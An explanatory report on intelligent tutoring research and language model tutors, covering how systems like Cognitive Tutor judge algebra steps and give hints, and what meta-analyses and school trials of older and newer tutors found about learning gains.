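# Lessons from intelligent tutoring research for deploying AI tutors safely in schools

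## How tutoring systems work and what language models change

An intelligent tutoring system (ITS) is a program that follows a student's work on a problem, gives feedback and hints that its developers wrote in advance, and chooses what the student should practise next. Researchers have built these systems since about 1970, and schools have used them since the 1980s, most widely for mathematics. Karbasi (2026), in *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence*, describes a loop common to all of them, in which the system estimates what the student understands, selects what comes next, and intervenes to support learning. A tutor built on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, does some of the same things, but it generates its replies during the conversation, so nobody has written or checked them beforehand.

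### From SCHOLAR to study modes

The first intelligent tutoring system was SCHOLAR, a conversation program that Jaime Carbonell presented in 1970. SCHOLAR and the student exchanged typed questions and answers about the geography of South America, and either could ask the questions. Corbett, Koedinger and Anderson (1997) recount in *Intelligent Tutoring Systems* that dialogue raised so many hard problems of language comprehension that researchers focused on those problems and gave less attention to how to teach well with a dialogue tutor.

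The tutoring systems that became widely used in classrooms avoided open conversation. In 1983 John Anderson's group at Carnegie Mellon University began work on tutors for the programming language LISP and for geometry proofs, mainly to test a theory of how people acquire skills. The LISP tutor checked a student's code almost symbol by symbol and responded at the first mistake. The group's later algebra tutor entered a Pittsburgh high school in 1992, for about 25 class periods that year, and grew into Cognitive Tutor, which Carnegie Learning now sells as MATHia. Koedinger, Brunskill and colleagues (2013) reported in *New Potentials for Data-Driven Intelligent Tutoring System Development and Optimization* that some 600,000 students a year were using Cognitive Tutor mathematics courses, about two days a week. The Carnegie Mellon group had first wanted its software to act like a private human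 tutor, but Anderson, Corbett and colleagues (1995) reported in *Cognitive Tutors* that the programs seemed to work better when they were presented as nonhuman tools.

Other designs developed during the same period. ALEKS, a commercial system from the 1990s, uses the dependencies between topics to map the possible states of a student's knowledge, and offers topics the student is ready for. ASSISTments, a free web platform that Neil and Cristina Heffernan started in the early 2000s, lets teachers assign problems, gives students feedback and hints as they work, and reports the results to the teacher. AutoTutor, from Arthur Graesser's group at the University of Memphis, returned to teaching through conversation. It asks a question, such as whether a truck or a car suffers the greater impact in a head-on collision, and the student types an explanation in English. The program then measures how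 closely the student's sentences resemble a list of correct and mistaken ideas that its developers wrote for that question. Vanacore, Closser and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* that such systems were expensive to write and had a limited conversational range.

Language models removed most of that expense. The nonprofit Khan Academy released its tutor Khanmigo, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, as a limited pilot on March 14, 2023 (Khan Academy, *Top AI-in-Education Moments of 2023*). Khan Academy counted 65,000 students and teachers in 53 districts in the pilot the following school year. General chatbots then gained tutoring modes. OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025, and in November 2026 *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026) announced that Google was bringing its equivalent, Guided Learning, to Search and Google Classroom.

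### One equation in a Cognitive Tutor

Before a student types anything in response to 3x + 5 = 20, the software has already solved the equation in every way its developers accept. It uses rules that each represent one piece of knowledge. For example, one rule is to subtract b from both sides when the goal is to solve ax + b = c. This rule produces 3x = 15, and a second rule produces x = 5. The developers also write faulty rules, called buggy rules, which reproduce mistakes that students often make.

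Suppose a student solving 3x + 5 = 20 enters 8x = 20. No correct rule produces that step, but a faulty rule that adds the 3 and the 5 as if both were plain numbers does. VanLehn (2006), in *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems*, gives a nearly identical example (2 + 3x = 20 turned into 5x = 20) and calls the error familiar to any experienced human tutor. The program marks the step as wrong at once and can show the message written for that faulty rule, such as a question about whether 3x and 5 can be added.

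If the student had entered 3x = 17, an arithmetic slip, there might be no matching rule. Cognitive Tutor treats any step it cannot match as an error, while SQL-Tutor, an ITS for database queries, accepts unmatched steps because its designers expected students to find correct solutions that nobody had anticipated. Either way, the program can explain only errors that someone has observed, understood and written a rule for. Corbett and colleagues say that their tutors of the 1990s mostly rejected a wrong step without trying to diagnose the misconception behind it.

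A student who is stuck can click for a hint. The usual order, in VanLehn's account, is to point to the relevant feature of the problem, then to teach the principle, then to state the step. For this equation the sequence might run:

1. "The left side has 5 added to the term with x."
2. "To undo an addition, subtract the same number from both sides."
3. "Subtract 5 from both sides. Enter 3x = 15."

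The third is the bottom-out hint, which gives the step away so that a student who is stuck can finish the problem and learn from the solution. The software builds these hints by filling numbers into templates, so two students who ask at the same point get the same words, and a teacher can read all the hints in advance. A tutor may also give a hint without being asked. VanLehn says that the algebra tutor offers one after two wrong steps in a row, while DataShop's *Cognitive Tutor Data*, a guide to the logs these tutors produce, says this typically happens at the third mistake.

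After each step, the program also updates the student model, its running estimate of which skills the student has learned. In Koedinger and colleagues' example for a similar equation, the student has an estimated 85% chance of knowing one rule and a 45% chance of knowing another. Our student's error with 8x = 20 lowers the estimate for the skill involved, and correct steps on later problems raise it. When the student finishes the equation, the program uses these estimates to pick the next one. If the student still seems weak at subtracting from both sides, it might choose 4x + 7 = 31. Under the mastery rule in the Carnegie Mellon tutors, students keep solving problems in a section until the estimate for every rule in it is close to 100%. Each skill has an on-screen bar that turns gold when its estimate reaches that level.

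VanLehn describes this as two loops, an inner loop that runs once per step and an outer loop that runs once per problem. Plenty of educational software has only the outer loop. The student solves 3x + 5 = 20 on paper, types in a value for x, and learns whether it is right. VanLehn (2012), in *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning*, calls this answer-based tutoring, and calls feedback and hints on each step of the solution step-based tutoring. An answer-based program is much cheaper to write and can still diagnose some mistakes. A student who wrote 8x = 20 would enter x = 2.5, and if the developers know that only one mistake leads to 2.5, they can attach a message to that answer. With most wrong answers, though, the program cannot identify where the student went wrong.

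### The same equation in a language model tutor

A language model produces text that plausibly continues the text it has received. Developers turn it into a tutor mostly by writing instructions in ordinary prose, which the software places before the student's first message. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) explains that study mode runs on such instructions, written by the company with teachers and other experts. On launch day, Willison (2025) reported in the blog post *OpenAI* that he had gotten ChatGPT to reveal what appears to be their full text. Khanmigo's software sends the model the exercise or video the student has open as well as instructions, as Sal Khan, Khan Academy's founder, explained in an interview in Piedmont Exedra's *AI in school* (2023).

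If the student tells a language model that 3x + 5 = 20 becomes 8x = 20, the reply will probably be a question about what 3x means or a suggestion to test the idea with a number in place of x, even though nobody wrote a rule for that mistake. The student can object, ask why the two terms don't combine, or ask for an example with apples, and get an answer each time. The student can also get a useful reply to the arithmetic slip 3x = 17, for which the older program might have shown only "wrong".

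| Part of tutoring | Cognitive Tutor | Typical language model tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a step | Matches it against correct and faulty rules | Generates a verdict as part of the reply |
| Explaining an error | Shows the message attached to the faulty rule | Converses freely, and the student can ask why |
| Hints | Fixed sequence with a bottom-out hint | New wording each time, no set order or end |
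| Student model | A probability for each skill | Often nothing beyond the text of the chats |
| Next problem and stopping point | Student model and mastery rule | The student, or the platform around the tutor |

A language model can still provide step-based tutoring if the student types in the steps. If the student types only "x = 2.5?", the tutoring becomes answer-based, although the model can ask to see the work. The model also judges steps differently, because it has no authored list of acceptable steps to check them against. A current model will rarely misjudge a step in an equation this easy, but on harder material its wrong judgements would read as fluently as its right ones.

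Language models change hints more. In a demonstration described in THE Journal's *Khan Academy Pilots GPT-4 Powered Tool Khanmigo for Teachers* (2023), a student asked Khanmigo for the answer to a mathematics question. Khanmigo replied that it is important to learn to solve problems independently, and asked a question back. The reply resembles the first hint in a sequence, but no set sequence follows it. Language models give varying output even for identical prompts, which *Large Language Models and Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Mishra, 2026) contrasts with the consistency of the older systems. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's study mode, it acknowledged that behaviour would be inconsistent from one conversation to another. One student may be given 3x = 15 on the second request, while another may get a fifth leading question and give up. Students can also switch study mode off in the middle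 of a conversation, and ChatGPT will then simply solve the equation.

The student model and the mastery rule are the parts that language model tutors most often lack. Study mode adjusts its level using a few questions and its memory of earlier chats, but a transcript is a poor substitute for an estimate of how well the student knows each skill. Vanacore and colleagues cite early evidence that language model tutors have trouble working out what a student knows, both at the start of a session and during it. Without a mastery rule, nothing requires the student to try another problem, such as 4x + 7 = 31, once x = 5 is on the screen.

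None of this is inherent in the technology. Khanmigo sits beside Khan Academy's own exercises, so the language model need not write them, and Rori, a mathematics tutor that runs over WhatsApp, takes students through predefined lessons. Vanacore and colleagues propose going further and having a traditional tutoring system's student model direct the language model. The student model would first estimate whether 8x = 20 is a slip by someone who knows better or a sign of a real gap. If it is a slip, the software would instruct the language model to give a light nudge. If it is a gap, the language model would ask the student how they got there and then perhaps show a worked example. Mishra and his co-authors instead propose using an ITS for structured material and the language model for open-ended exploration, where variety is an advantage. Neither publication tests its design on students.

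### Effect sizes and fair comparisons

Studies of tutors usually report an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. If students without a tutor average 60 on a test, with an SD of 20, and students with one average 68, the effect size is 8/20, or 0.4 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student with a tutor then does better than about 66% of the students without one, up from 50%. With an SD of 10, the same eight points would be an effect size of 0.8 SD, and the figure would be about 79%. This is why Corbett and colleagues warn that effect sizes from different groups of students are not perfectly comparable.

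How much a reported gain reveals about a tutor depends on the comparison behind it. In the mid-1990s, Pittsburgh students who used the algebra tutor scored one standard deviation above comparable students in traditional algebra classes on problems that combined tables, graphs and equations. But the students with the tutor had also followed a new curriculum built around such problems. Corbett and colleagues say they could not separate the tutor's effect from the curriculum's, though they had found gains of similar size in earlier studies that held the curriculum constant.

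Comparisons can also mislead when students or schools choose whether to use a tutor. Students who choose one may be more motivated than their classmates, or further behind, and schools that volunteer for a new product may have stronger teachers. Any of these differences could raise or lower scores even if the software has no effect. Random assignment addresses this problem because chance alone decides who gets the tutor. In a large enough trial, the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. Researchers in schools often randomly assign whole classes, grades or schools, a design called a cluster randomized trial, because classmates share teachers and answers. *One Click Away* is a two-year cluster randomized trial of Khanmigo in 18 Tennessee middle schools.

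### Two senses of "safe"

A safe tutor meets two conditions. First, students learn at least as much with it as they would have without it. The evidence for this has to come from an unassisted test, which students take without access to the tutor, because a good score with the tutor available may reflect its answers rather than the students' learning. Second, the tutor does not mislead or harm students, whether by teaching them something false or by responding badly to a child in distress.

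Public argument tends to mix up whether an AI tutor is safe with whether it helps students learn. When Microsoft made safety and privacy commitments for AI in schools in December 2026, Keierleber, in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*, reported them alongside complaints from parents about too much reliance on AI and unclear benefits for learning. Privacy terms do not address those complaints. A tutor could be polite, discreet and correct in every reply and still leave students worse off, for example by replacing work they would otherwise have done. Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, suspect something like this happened at a large American university, where access to a course tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD among sections of the same course. Conversely, a tutor that raises a district's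 average score may still give a few students dangerous advice, which the average would not show.

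## Learning gains from earlier tutoring systems

Researchers have made more than a hundred comparisons between students who used an intelligent tutoring system and students who did not. The reported effects range from a gain of about three standard deviations to a loss of more than half a standard deviation. Differences in software quality explain some of this range, but much of it comes from the choice of test, comparison group and school. A buyer who knew only the most famous figures would have expected gains several times as large as those schools usually got.

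### The two-sigma claim

The best-known figure in the field comes from human tutors. Bloom (1984), in *The 2 Sigma Problem*, reported experiments by two doctoral students, Anania and Burke, who randomly assigned pupils in grades four, five and eight to one of three ways of learning probability or cartography. Some had ordinary lessons in a class of about 30. Others had the same lessons with mastery learning, in which pupils take short tests, get help with whatever they missed, and take a retest. The rest worked with a tutor, alone or in groups of two or three, and also took the short tests. After 11 lessons over three weeks, the average tutored pupil scored about two standard deviations (two sigma) above the ordinary class average, higher than 98% of that class. The average pupil under mastery learning scored about one standard deviation above the ordinary class average.

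Bloom considered one-to-one tutoring too expensive for most societies and asked researchers to find affordable methods that worked as well. Software was an obvious candidate, and its target became a gain of two standard deviations, or "two sigma".

The two-sigma figure combines the effects of two treatments, because the tutored pupils also had mastery learning. Kulik and Fletcher (2016) point out in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* that mastery learning without tutors raised scores by 1.2 SD in these experiments. Tutors added the other 0.8 SD, and neither dissertation tested tutoring alone. Kulik and Fletcher also collected five reviews of human tutoring, which found average effects between 0.30 and 0.79 SD, with a median of 0.40, all well below two sigma. Three of the five covered tutoring by other pupils, which may be less effective than tutoring by a trained adult.

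### Finer steps and the plateau

Many researchers thought human tutors did well because they could respond to a half-finished thought, while even a step-based program waits for a finished line of working. VanLehn (2011) called this the interaction granularity hypothesis. It predicts that students learn more when a tutor responds to smaller units of work. Some developers had therefore built substep-based tutors, such as AutoTutor, which discuss the reasoning behind a step. With 3x + 5 = 20, such a tutor might ask why the student subtracted 5 before dividing by 3.

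VanLehn checked the hypothesis in a review of experiments published the same year. These are the average effects that VanLehn gives for each kind of tutoring against no tutoring:

| Kind of tutoring | Average effect (SD) | Comparisons | Statistically reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-based | 0.31 | 165 | 40% |
| Step-based | 0.76 | 28 | 68% |
| Substep-based | 0.40 | 26 | 54% |
| Human | 0.79 | 10 | 80% |

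The average learning gain more than doubles from answer-based to step-based tutoring, then stops rising. Experiments that directly compared two kinds of tutor showed a similar pattern. Substep-based tutors beat step-based ones by an average of 0.16 SD, but none of the 11 differences was reliable. Human tutors beat step-based software by an average of 0.21 SD, with three of the ten differences reliable, and did slightly worse than substep-based software. VanLehn concluded that learning plateaus once a tutor responds to each step.

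Kulik and Fletcher convincingly explain the odd drop to 0.40 for substep-based tutors. Several of those experiments compared the tutor with a text that covered the same content, often taken from the tutor's own explanations, and students learn a good deal from such a text. When Kulik and Fletcher kept only experiments that used ordinary teaching as the comparison, step-based tutors averaged 0.60 SD and substep-based tutors 0.63. The substep-based tutors therefore did about as well as the step-based ones, although they were harder to build. Language model tutors make it easy to discuss the reasoning behind a step, but these results are a reason not to assume that students will learn more from such discussion.

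The 0.76 is a poor forecast for a school. VanLehn took the outcome with the largest effect from each experiment and left out every evaluation of Cognitive Tutor because students using it also had a different textbook and different classroom activities. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper (2013) note both choices in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*. Those choices suit a scientist who wants to isolate the effect of tutoring, but American schools were more likely to buy Cognitive Tutor than any other ITS, and they bought it with the textbook.

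### Why the reviews disagree

Three later meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of many studies, found very different average gains. Kulik and Fletcher started with about 550 reports, kept 50 evaluations, and found a median gain of 0.66 SD, enough to move an average student from the 50th to the 75th percentile. Students with the tutor scored higher in 46 of the 50 evaluations. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper covered only school mathematics, using 26 reports on 34 separate student samples. They estimated the average gain over regular classroom teaching at 0.01 to 0.09 SD, depending on the statistical method and on whether they adjusted for earlier scores. In most of these analyses, they could not distinguish the gain from zero.

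*Intelligent Tutoring Systems and Learning Outcomes* (Ma, Adesope and colleagues, 2014) pooled 107 effects from 14,321 participants and found an average effect of 0.41 SD, between the other estimates. Students who used an intelligent tutoring system did better than students in large classes, students using other educational software and students working alone from textbooks. They did about as well as students taught in small groups or by a human tutor.

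The reviews disagree partly about which studies to count. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper included products such as Plato Algebra and Larson Algebra, which Kulik and Fletcher reject as answer-based programs. They also accepted some studies in which the groups differed widely at the start. Kulik and Fletcher's objections are fair, but their own selection favors higher estimates. They left out results from poorly run implementations because they did not consider these a proper test of the software. In a 1993 study of a geometry tutor, students of a teacher who had used such software before gained 0.96 SD, while students of two teachers new to it lost 0.23 SD. The main average includes only the 0.96 result, although most schools that adopt a tutor start with teachers who have never used one.

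The students differed too. More than half of Kulik and Fletcher's evaluations were in colleges or other settings beyond high school, where the average gain was 0.75 SD, against 0.44 in schools. The two largest effects, 1.97 and 3.18 SD, came from a tutor that trained US Navy technicians full time for weeks. Cooper and Steenbergen-Hu (2014) themselves found a moderate positive effect in *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of intelligent tutoring systems on college students*. One possible reason is that college students are better at working alone with software.

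Average gains were also larger in smaller evaluations. In Kulik and Fletcher's review, evaluations with up to 80 participants averaged 0.78 SD, and those with more than 250 averaged 0.30. Kulik and Fletcher gave every evaluation equal weight, so one with 24 participants counted as much as one with 9,840. In Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper's data, before adjustment for earlier scores, students gained about a quarter of a standard deviation when they used tutors for less than a school year and roughly nothing when they used them for a year or longer. The novelty may wear off, but the longer studies also tended to be larger and more rigorous, with less help from researchers in the classroom.

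### Local and standardized tests

The kind of test was the best predictor of an evaluation's result. In the 38 of Kulik and Fletcher's evaluations that used local tests, written by researchers or teachers for the study, the average gain was 0.73 SD. In the nine that relied on standardized tests, such as state examinations and published tests, it was 0.13 SD. For school mathematics alone, the figures were 0.72 and 0.10. When Kulik and Fletcher compared only evaluations with the same kind of test, study size, subject and student age no longer predicted the effect.

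Gains are also smaller on standardized tests than on researchers' own tests when the same students take both, so differences between studies cannot fully explain the gap. In Pittsburgh in the 1990s, the algebra tutor's gain was one standard deviation (SD) on the researchers' problem-solving tests and 0.36 SD on standardized tests. In a later evaluation of a pre-algebra version, seventh graders gained 0.71 SD on the local test and 0.18 SD on multiple-choice questions from state, national and international assessments.

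Much of the gap between gains on local and standardized tests arises because standardized tests cover more than the skills a tutor improves. Suppose a tutor raises students' scores by 20 percentage points on word problems with linear equations and changes nothing else. A local test made up of such problems would show the full 20 points. If they made up only a fifth of a state test, the average would rise by four points. With a standard deviation of 20 points on both tests, the same learning would count as 1.0 SD on the local test and 0.2 SD on the state test. Question format can widen the gap, because Cognitive Tutor had students construct solutions, while the standardized tests mostly had them choose among answers.

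A local test can also overstate how much a tutor helps. The people who write it know what the tutor teaches, and often they built the tutor. Kulik and Fletcher excluded evaluations whose tests reused questions from the teaching materials, which removes the worst cases but not subtler ones. They still argue for using both kinds of test, since a standardized test may miss the skills a program was designed to teach. Using both is reasonable for judging whether a tutor works as its designers intended, but the standardized test matters more for judging whether it is safe, in the sense that students don't learn less overall by using it. Time with a tutor replaces time on something else, and a test limited to the tutor's topics doesn't measure what students failed to learn in the meantime.

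Other teaching methods also produce smaller gains on standardized tests than on local ones. Kulik and Fletcher cite reviews in which the gain fell from 0.57 SD to 0.29 for mastery learning and from 0.88 to 0.32 for a method of teaching reading comprehension.

Ma and colleagues found nearly the same average gain on tests that researchers had written (0.41 SD) as on standardized tests (0.42 SD). They covered many more subjects and kinds of comparison, so the standardized tests in their sample may have matched the teaching more closely. When they used a method of averaging that gives large studies most of the weight, the gain on standardized tests fell to 0.27 SD, while the gain on researcher-written tests barely changed, at 0.40 SD. In their data, the gap between the two kinds of test therefore seems to occur mainly in the large studies, which most resemble ordinary adoption by schools.

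### Large trials in ordinary schools

In 2007 Dynarski and colleagues published a trial of reading and mathematics software for the US Department of Education. They randomly assigned volunteer teachers either to use one of the products for a school year or to teach as usual, and then gave students standardized tests. Average scores did not differ significantly between the two groups in first- and fourth-grade reading or in mathematics. In the mathematics part of the trial, sixth graders used one of three programs that Kulik and Fletcher would not call intelligent tutors, while algebra classes used Cognitive Tutor, Plato or Larson. The trial is therefore better evidence about buying educational software in general than about step-based tutoring.

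A 2009 follow-up with new students and fewer products was inconclusive. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper calculated that the algebra effect changed from slightly negative in the original trial to slightly positive in the follow-up, while the sixth-grade effect changed in the opposite direction. Kulik and Fletcher report that in the follow-up, students using Cognitive Tutor in 11 schools spent about 36 hours on the program over the year and scored 0.06 SD below the comparison group.

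John Pane and colleagues at the RAND Corporation ran the largest test of a single ITS. They paired similar middle and high schools in seven states and randomly assigned one school in each pair to adopt Cognitive Tutor Algebra I. They tested the whole course as Carnegie Learning sold it, typically with three classroom lessons and two computer lessons a week. Schools adopted it much as they would have outside a trial. In the first year, students in the adopting schools scored 0.06 SD lower than those in the other schools, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the second year, they scored 0.20 SD higher.

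The second-year gain was about the same size in middle schools as in high schools, but only the high school result was statistically significant. Each year's test covered a new group of nearly 10,000 students, so the improvement did not come from students spending a second year with the software. The most likely explanation is that the teachers had more experience, although the trial did not vary experience on purpose. The 1993 geometry study suggests what experience might change. The teacher who had used such software before walked around the room, helping individual students and giving others harder questions. The two teachers who were new to it treated the program as a replacement for themselves and graded papers while the class worked.

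In an earlier RAND trial in eight Baltimore County high schools, students using Cognitive Tutor Geometry scored 0.19 standard deviations below those in ordinary geometry classes.

ASSISTments requires less change from a school, because teachers can use it for homework they would have set anyway. In an early experiment, 28 fifth graders did one assignment on paper and another on the web platform, with a test before and after each. Their gains were 0.61 SD larger with the platform. *Online Mathematics Homework Increases Student Achievement* (Roschelle et al., 2016) reports a later randomized trial in 43 schools in Maine, where every seventh grader had a laptop to take home. Teachers in half the schools received training and used ASSISTments for homework, while the others continued as before. After a year, students with ASSISTments scored 0.18 SD higher on a standardized test, and those who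 had started out weakest gained the most. The pandemic disrupted a replication in North Carolina, which found a gain of about 0.10 SD on the state test that students took a year after using the platform.

| Trial | Students | Effect on a standardized test (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Federal study, sixth-grade mathematics | 3,136 | 0.14 |
| Federal study, algebra | 1,404 | −0.07 |
| RAND, Cognitive Tutor Geometry | 699 | −0.19 |
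| RAND, Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, first year | nearly 10,000 | −0.06 |
| RAND, Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, second year | nearly 10,000 | 0.20 |
| ASSISTments, Maine | 2,850 | 0.18 |

The two federal figures are Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper's estimates, adjusted for earlier scores. All six figures are far below the medians that made intelligent tutoring famous, and three are negative. The two clear gains were in the second year of the algebra trial, when teachers had a year's practice with the software, and in Maine, where teachers had been trained to use the software's reports.

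### Developer-run and independent evaluations

Kulik and Fletcher list 15 evaluations of Cognitive Tutor and its predecessors. Members of the Carnegie Mellon group or of Carnegie Learning wrote eight of them, and the median effect in those eight is about 0.57 SD. The median effect in the other seven is 0.03 SD.

The choice of test accounts for some of the difference, since the developers mostly wrote their own tests and the outsiders mostly used standardized ones. But a gap remains on standardized tests alone, where the average is 0.27 SD across four evaluations by developers and 0.02 SD across six by outsiders. With so few studies, one or two unusual schools could shift either average.

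Bias is only one possible reason why developers' own studies find larger gains. Developers tend to work with schools they know, train the teachers themselves and fix faults quickly, so they may be measuring a better version of the program than a distant district will get. In its first year at the US Naval Academy, the Andes physics tutor had few exercises and many bugs, and its effect on the main course exams was 0.21 SD. In later years, with more exercises and fewer bugs, the effect averaged 0.57 SD.

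The average gain also depends on whether unpublished studies are counted. Before adjustment for earlier scores, the journal studies in Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper's review averaged nearly 0.3 SD, while government reports, dissertations and other unpublished work averaged about zero. The unpublished work included Carnegie Learning's own reports from 2001 and 2002, which contain one gain of 0.45 SD, one result of exactly zero and three losses, the largest 0.66 SD in a sample of 58 middle school students.

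### What a school could have expected

The field trials suggest that a district buying a well-made mathematics ITS around 2015, for ordinary teachers to use without researchers on hand, should have expected no measurable gain on standardized tests in the first year. Once teachers had learned to work with the program, the district could reasonably have hoped for a gain of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. A gain of 0.2 moves an average student from the 50th to about the 58th percentile. Gains on the specific skills that students practised with the tutor could have been several times larger.

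Opinions differ on whether these gains are large enough to matter. Slavin and colleagues, in a 2009 review of mathematics programs, treated anything below 0.20 SD as too small to matter, and most of the field trials fell below that threshold. But even 0.1 SD across a whole grade may be worthwhile for a product that fits into existing homework. A district comparing such a product with human tutoring would have had to consider the 0.40 SD gain typical of tutoring programs and what those programs cost.

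The district would also have had reason to monitor its weakest students. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper found three studies of low achievers, in which the tutored students did worse on average, by 0.18 SD after adjustment for earlier scores. They suggest that such students may lack the background knowledge and self-discipline needed to work alone with a program. The evidence is limited, and the result from Maine contradicts it, though teachers there saw a report on each night's homework and could step in the next day.

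## Learning gains from language model tutors

Most research on language models in education does not test whether they cause students to learn more. By the end of June 2026, the AI Hub for Education, a project at Stanford University, had collected 1,686 papers on AI in schools. That November, Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, counted 52 that gave strong evidence of cause and effect, because researchers had either assigned the AI at random or compared groups that were similar at the start. Of those 52 papers, 42 were on tools for students.

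The team's previous review, in March 2026, found no such studies of students in American schools. The November review adds five, but only one randomly assigned students in ordinary schools to an AI tutor, and they used it for a single class period. Another used records from ALEKS to see how students' practice changed after ChatGPT appeared, so it did not test a tutor. Two compared sixth graders who used a reading and writing tool with others who did not, without random assignment. In the fifth, researchers recruited 58 high school students through a research company.

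Walker and colleagues also found little evidence on lasting gains. When American students who had used AI were still ahead on a later test, they took that test only three days to a week afterwards. The count of 52 is incomplete because the team searches mainly preprints. Their tables omit three of the best-known positive trials, from Harvard, Nigeria and Ghana.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) provides the most useful single average. It pools 14 randomized studies that compared students with and without AI on unassisted tests. The average effect was 0.19 SD (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). Nine of the studies took place in higher education, several with fewer than 120 participants. Individual estimates range from a loss of 0.19 SD among Turkish high school students who practised with plain GPT-4 to a gain of 0.86 SD among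 undergraduates who reviewed engineering material with a structured set of prompts.

### Choosing the comparison

A tutor's effect size depends partly on the comparison group. Suppose students spend two extra hours a week on mathematics with a language model tutor and then average 57 on a test with a standard deviation of 20. Students with no extra mathematics average 50, those who spent the same two hours in an ordinary lesson average 54, and those who spent them with an older ITS average 56. The tutor's effect is 0.35 SD, 0.15 SD or 0.05 SD, depending on which group the researchers compare it with.

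All three figures would be correct, but each suits a different decision. A government that cannot staff after-school classes could reasonably act on the 0.35 figure. A school considering replacing a lesson with the tutor needs the 0.15 figure. A district that already pays for MATHia needs the 0.05 figure, because that is all the language model would add.

### Extra tutoring against no extra tutoring

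In Nigeria, De Simone and colleagues (2025) at the World Bank evaluated a six-week after-school English programme in which secondary students used Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4, with guidance from teachers. The researchers randomly assigned 759 students to the programme or a comparison group. Contractor and Reyes report that students in the programme gained 0.24 SD on a test of English and 0.21 SD on their school's regular end-of-term exam. The exam result is more reassuring because the researchers did not write the exam. De Simone and colleagues also report a combined score that includes knowledge of AI and digital skills, which the programme taught directly and the comparison group had no reason to know.

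In a longer trial in Ghana, Henkel and colleagues (2024) studied about 1,000 pupils in grades 3 to 9. All had their normal mathematics lessons, and some also used Rori, the WhatsApp mathematics tutor, for two half-hour sessions a week. After eight months the Rori group was ahead by 0.37 SD. *Can an AI Tutor Improve Math Scores?* (2025) gives the same figure.

Both programmes gave students more teaching than the comparison group received, so neither trial can separate the effect of the tutor from the effect of the extra time. An extra hour a week with a workbook and an attentive adult might have produced much of the same gain. The Nigerian students also had teachers in the room. Human tutoring programmes, many of which also add time, average 0.29 SD in a review that Contractor and Reyes cite, so the two results are about what one would expect from decent extra tutoring, which is still valuable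 where students would otherwise get none.

Rori's result is also weak evidence about generated replies, because the tutor takes pupils through predefined lessons. Edtech Insiders' *Balancing the Equation* credits Rori's success to giving hints and guiding questions before any solution, an order familiar from older tutors. The trial may be better evidence about delivering a traditional tutor cheaply by phone than about language models.

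### Tutors against ordinary teaching

The most quoted trial, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin and colleagues, 2025), took place in an introductory physics course at Harvard. The 194 students learned one topic at home with a GPT-4 tutor and another in class, a week apart, and half used the tutor first. The class was a demanding comparison because students worked through problems together, with instructors available to help, instead of listening to a lecture. The researchers gave the tutor correct solutions to every problem and instructed it to reveal one step at a time. The median learning gain with the tutor was more than double the gain in class, and the median student spent 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with 60 minutes in class.

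Extra time cannot explain that result. But the trial covered only two lessons, with a test right after each, and the people who built the tutor also taught the course. Harvard students are also unusually good at working alone. The trial therefore supports a claim about carefully prepared lessons for able students, not about a year of school. When Liu and colleagues tested a course tutor over a semester at another American university, grades fell.

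The trial in Sierra Leone is more informative for schools. Google's LearnLM team and the organization Fab AI randomly assigned 48 mathematics classes in grades 7 and 8 either to use Gemini's Guided Learning in half of their weekly lessons or to continue as usual. Students worked in pairs with the tutor on objectives their teacher had set, then discussed the work as a class. Walker and colleagues report that after eight weeks, the classes with Guided Learning scored 0.258 SD higher on an unassisted test than the other classes.

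The tutor replaced ordinary lesson time, which makes this a fairer test than an after-school programme. The gain can't be attributed to Gemini alone, because the pair work, set objectives and discussions may have helped even without it. The analysis covered 1,423 of the 1,763 students enrolled, so about a fifth were missing. Google was evaluating its own product, and developers' evaluations of earlier tutors tended to find larger gains than outsiders' did. Students who were already better at mathematics gained more, whereas in Maine the weakest students had gained the most from ASSISTments. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a tutor could raise a school's average while widening the gap between its students.

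Some evidence from American schools comes from comparisons without random assignment. Schechter and colleagues (2025) studied Coursemojo, a tool that questions sixth graders about their reading and gives feedback on their writing. In 12 schools, students who used it scored about eight points higher on Tennessee's state test than students in standard English classes. In another 13 schools, users scored 10.5 points higher on the Texas state test but did no better on a second standardized test, NWEA's MAP.

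The largest recent study of this kind concerns Goblins, a mathematics practice site whose AI tutor talks, types and draws on a shared whiteboard. In 2025–26 the Deer Valley district in Arizona offered it to 6,000 middle schoolers. In *Same researcher, opposite results*, Barshay (2026) reports that students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end standardized mathematics test than similar students who used it less or not at all. Accelerate, the nonprofit that commissioned the study, equates this to three extra months of learning.

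Students who solve more problems may be more motivated, and might have scored higher even without Goblins. The results are also harder to interpret because some teachers gave Goblins to struggling students, some to whole classes and some to nobody. Barshay concludes that the study cannot prove Goblins caused the gain, and Accelerate hopes to commission a randomized trial.

### Tutors against textbooks, search and notes

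Results are mixed when language model tutors are compared with tools students already have, such as a book or a search engine. Taneja and colleagues (2026) had 124 people with a biology major study meiosis with one of three tools, all based on the same textbook. Those who used a chatbot that showed text and images scored higher than those who used a text-only chatbot, but no higher than those who searched the textbook. Henze and colleagues (2026) had 50 student teachers in Germany analyze physics data with either a GPT-4o chatbot or Excel, and found no significant difference in what they learned.

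Neither result rules out a benefit from chatbots. With about 25 students in each group, an experiment like Henze's would miss a true gain of 0.4 SD more often than detect it. But the results fit earlier research, in which AutoTutor and similar systems also looked weaker when researchers compared them with a good text.

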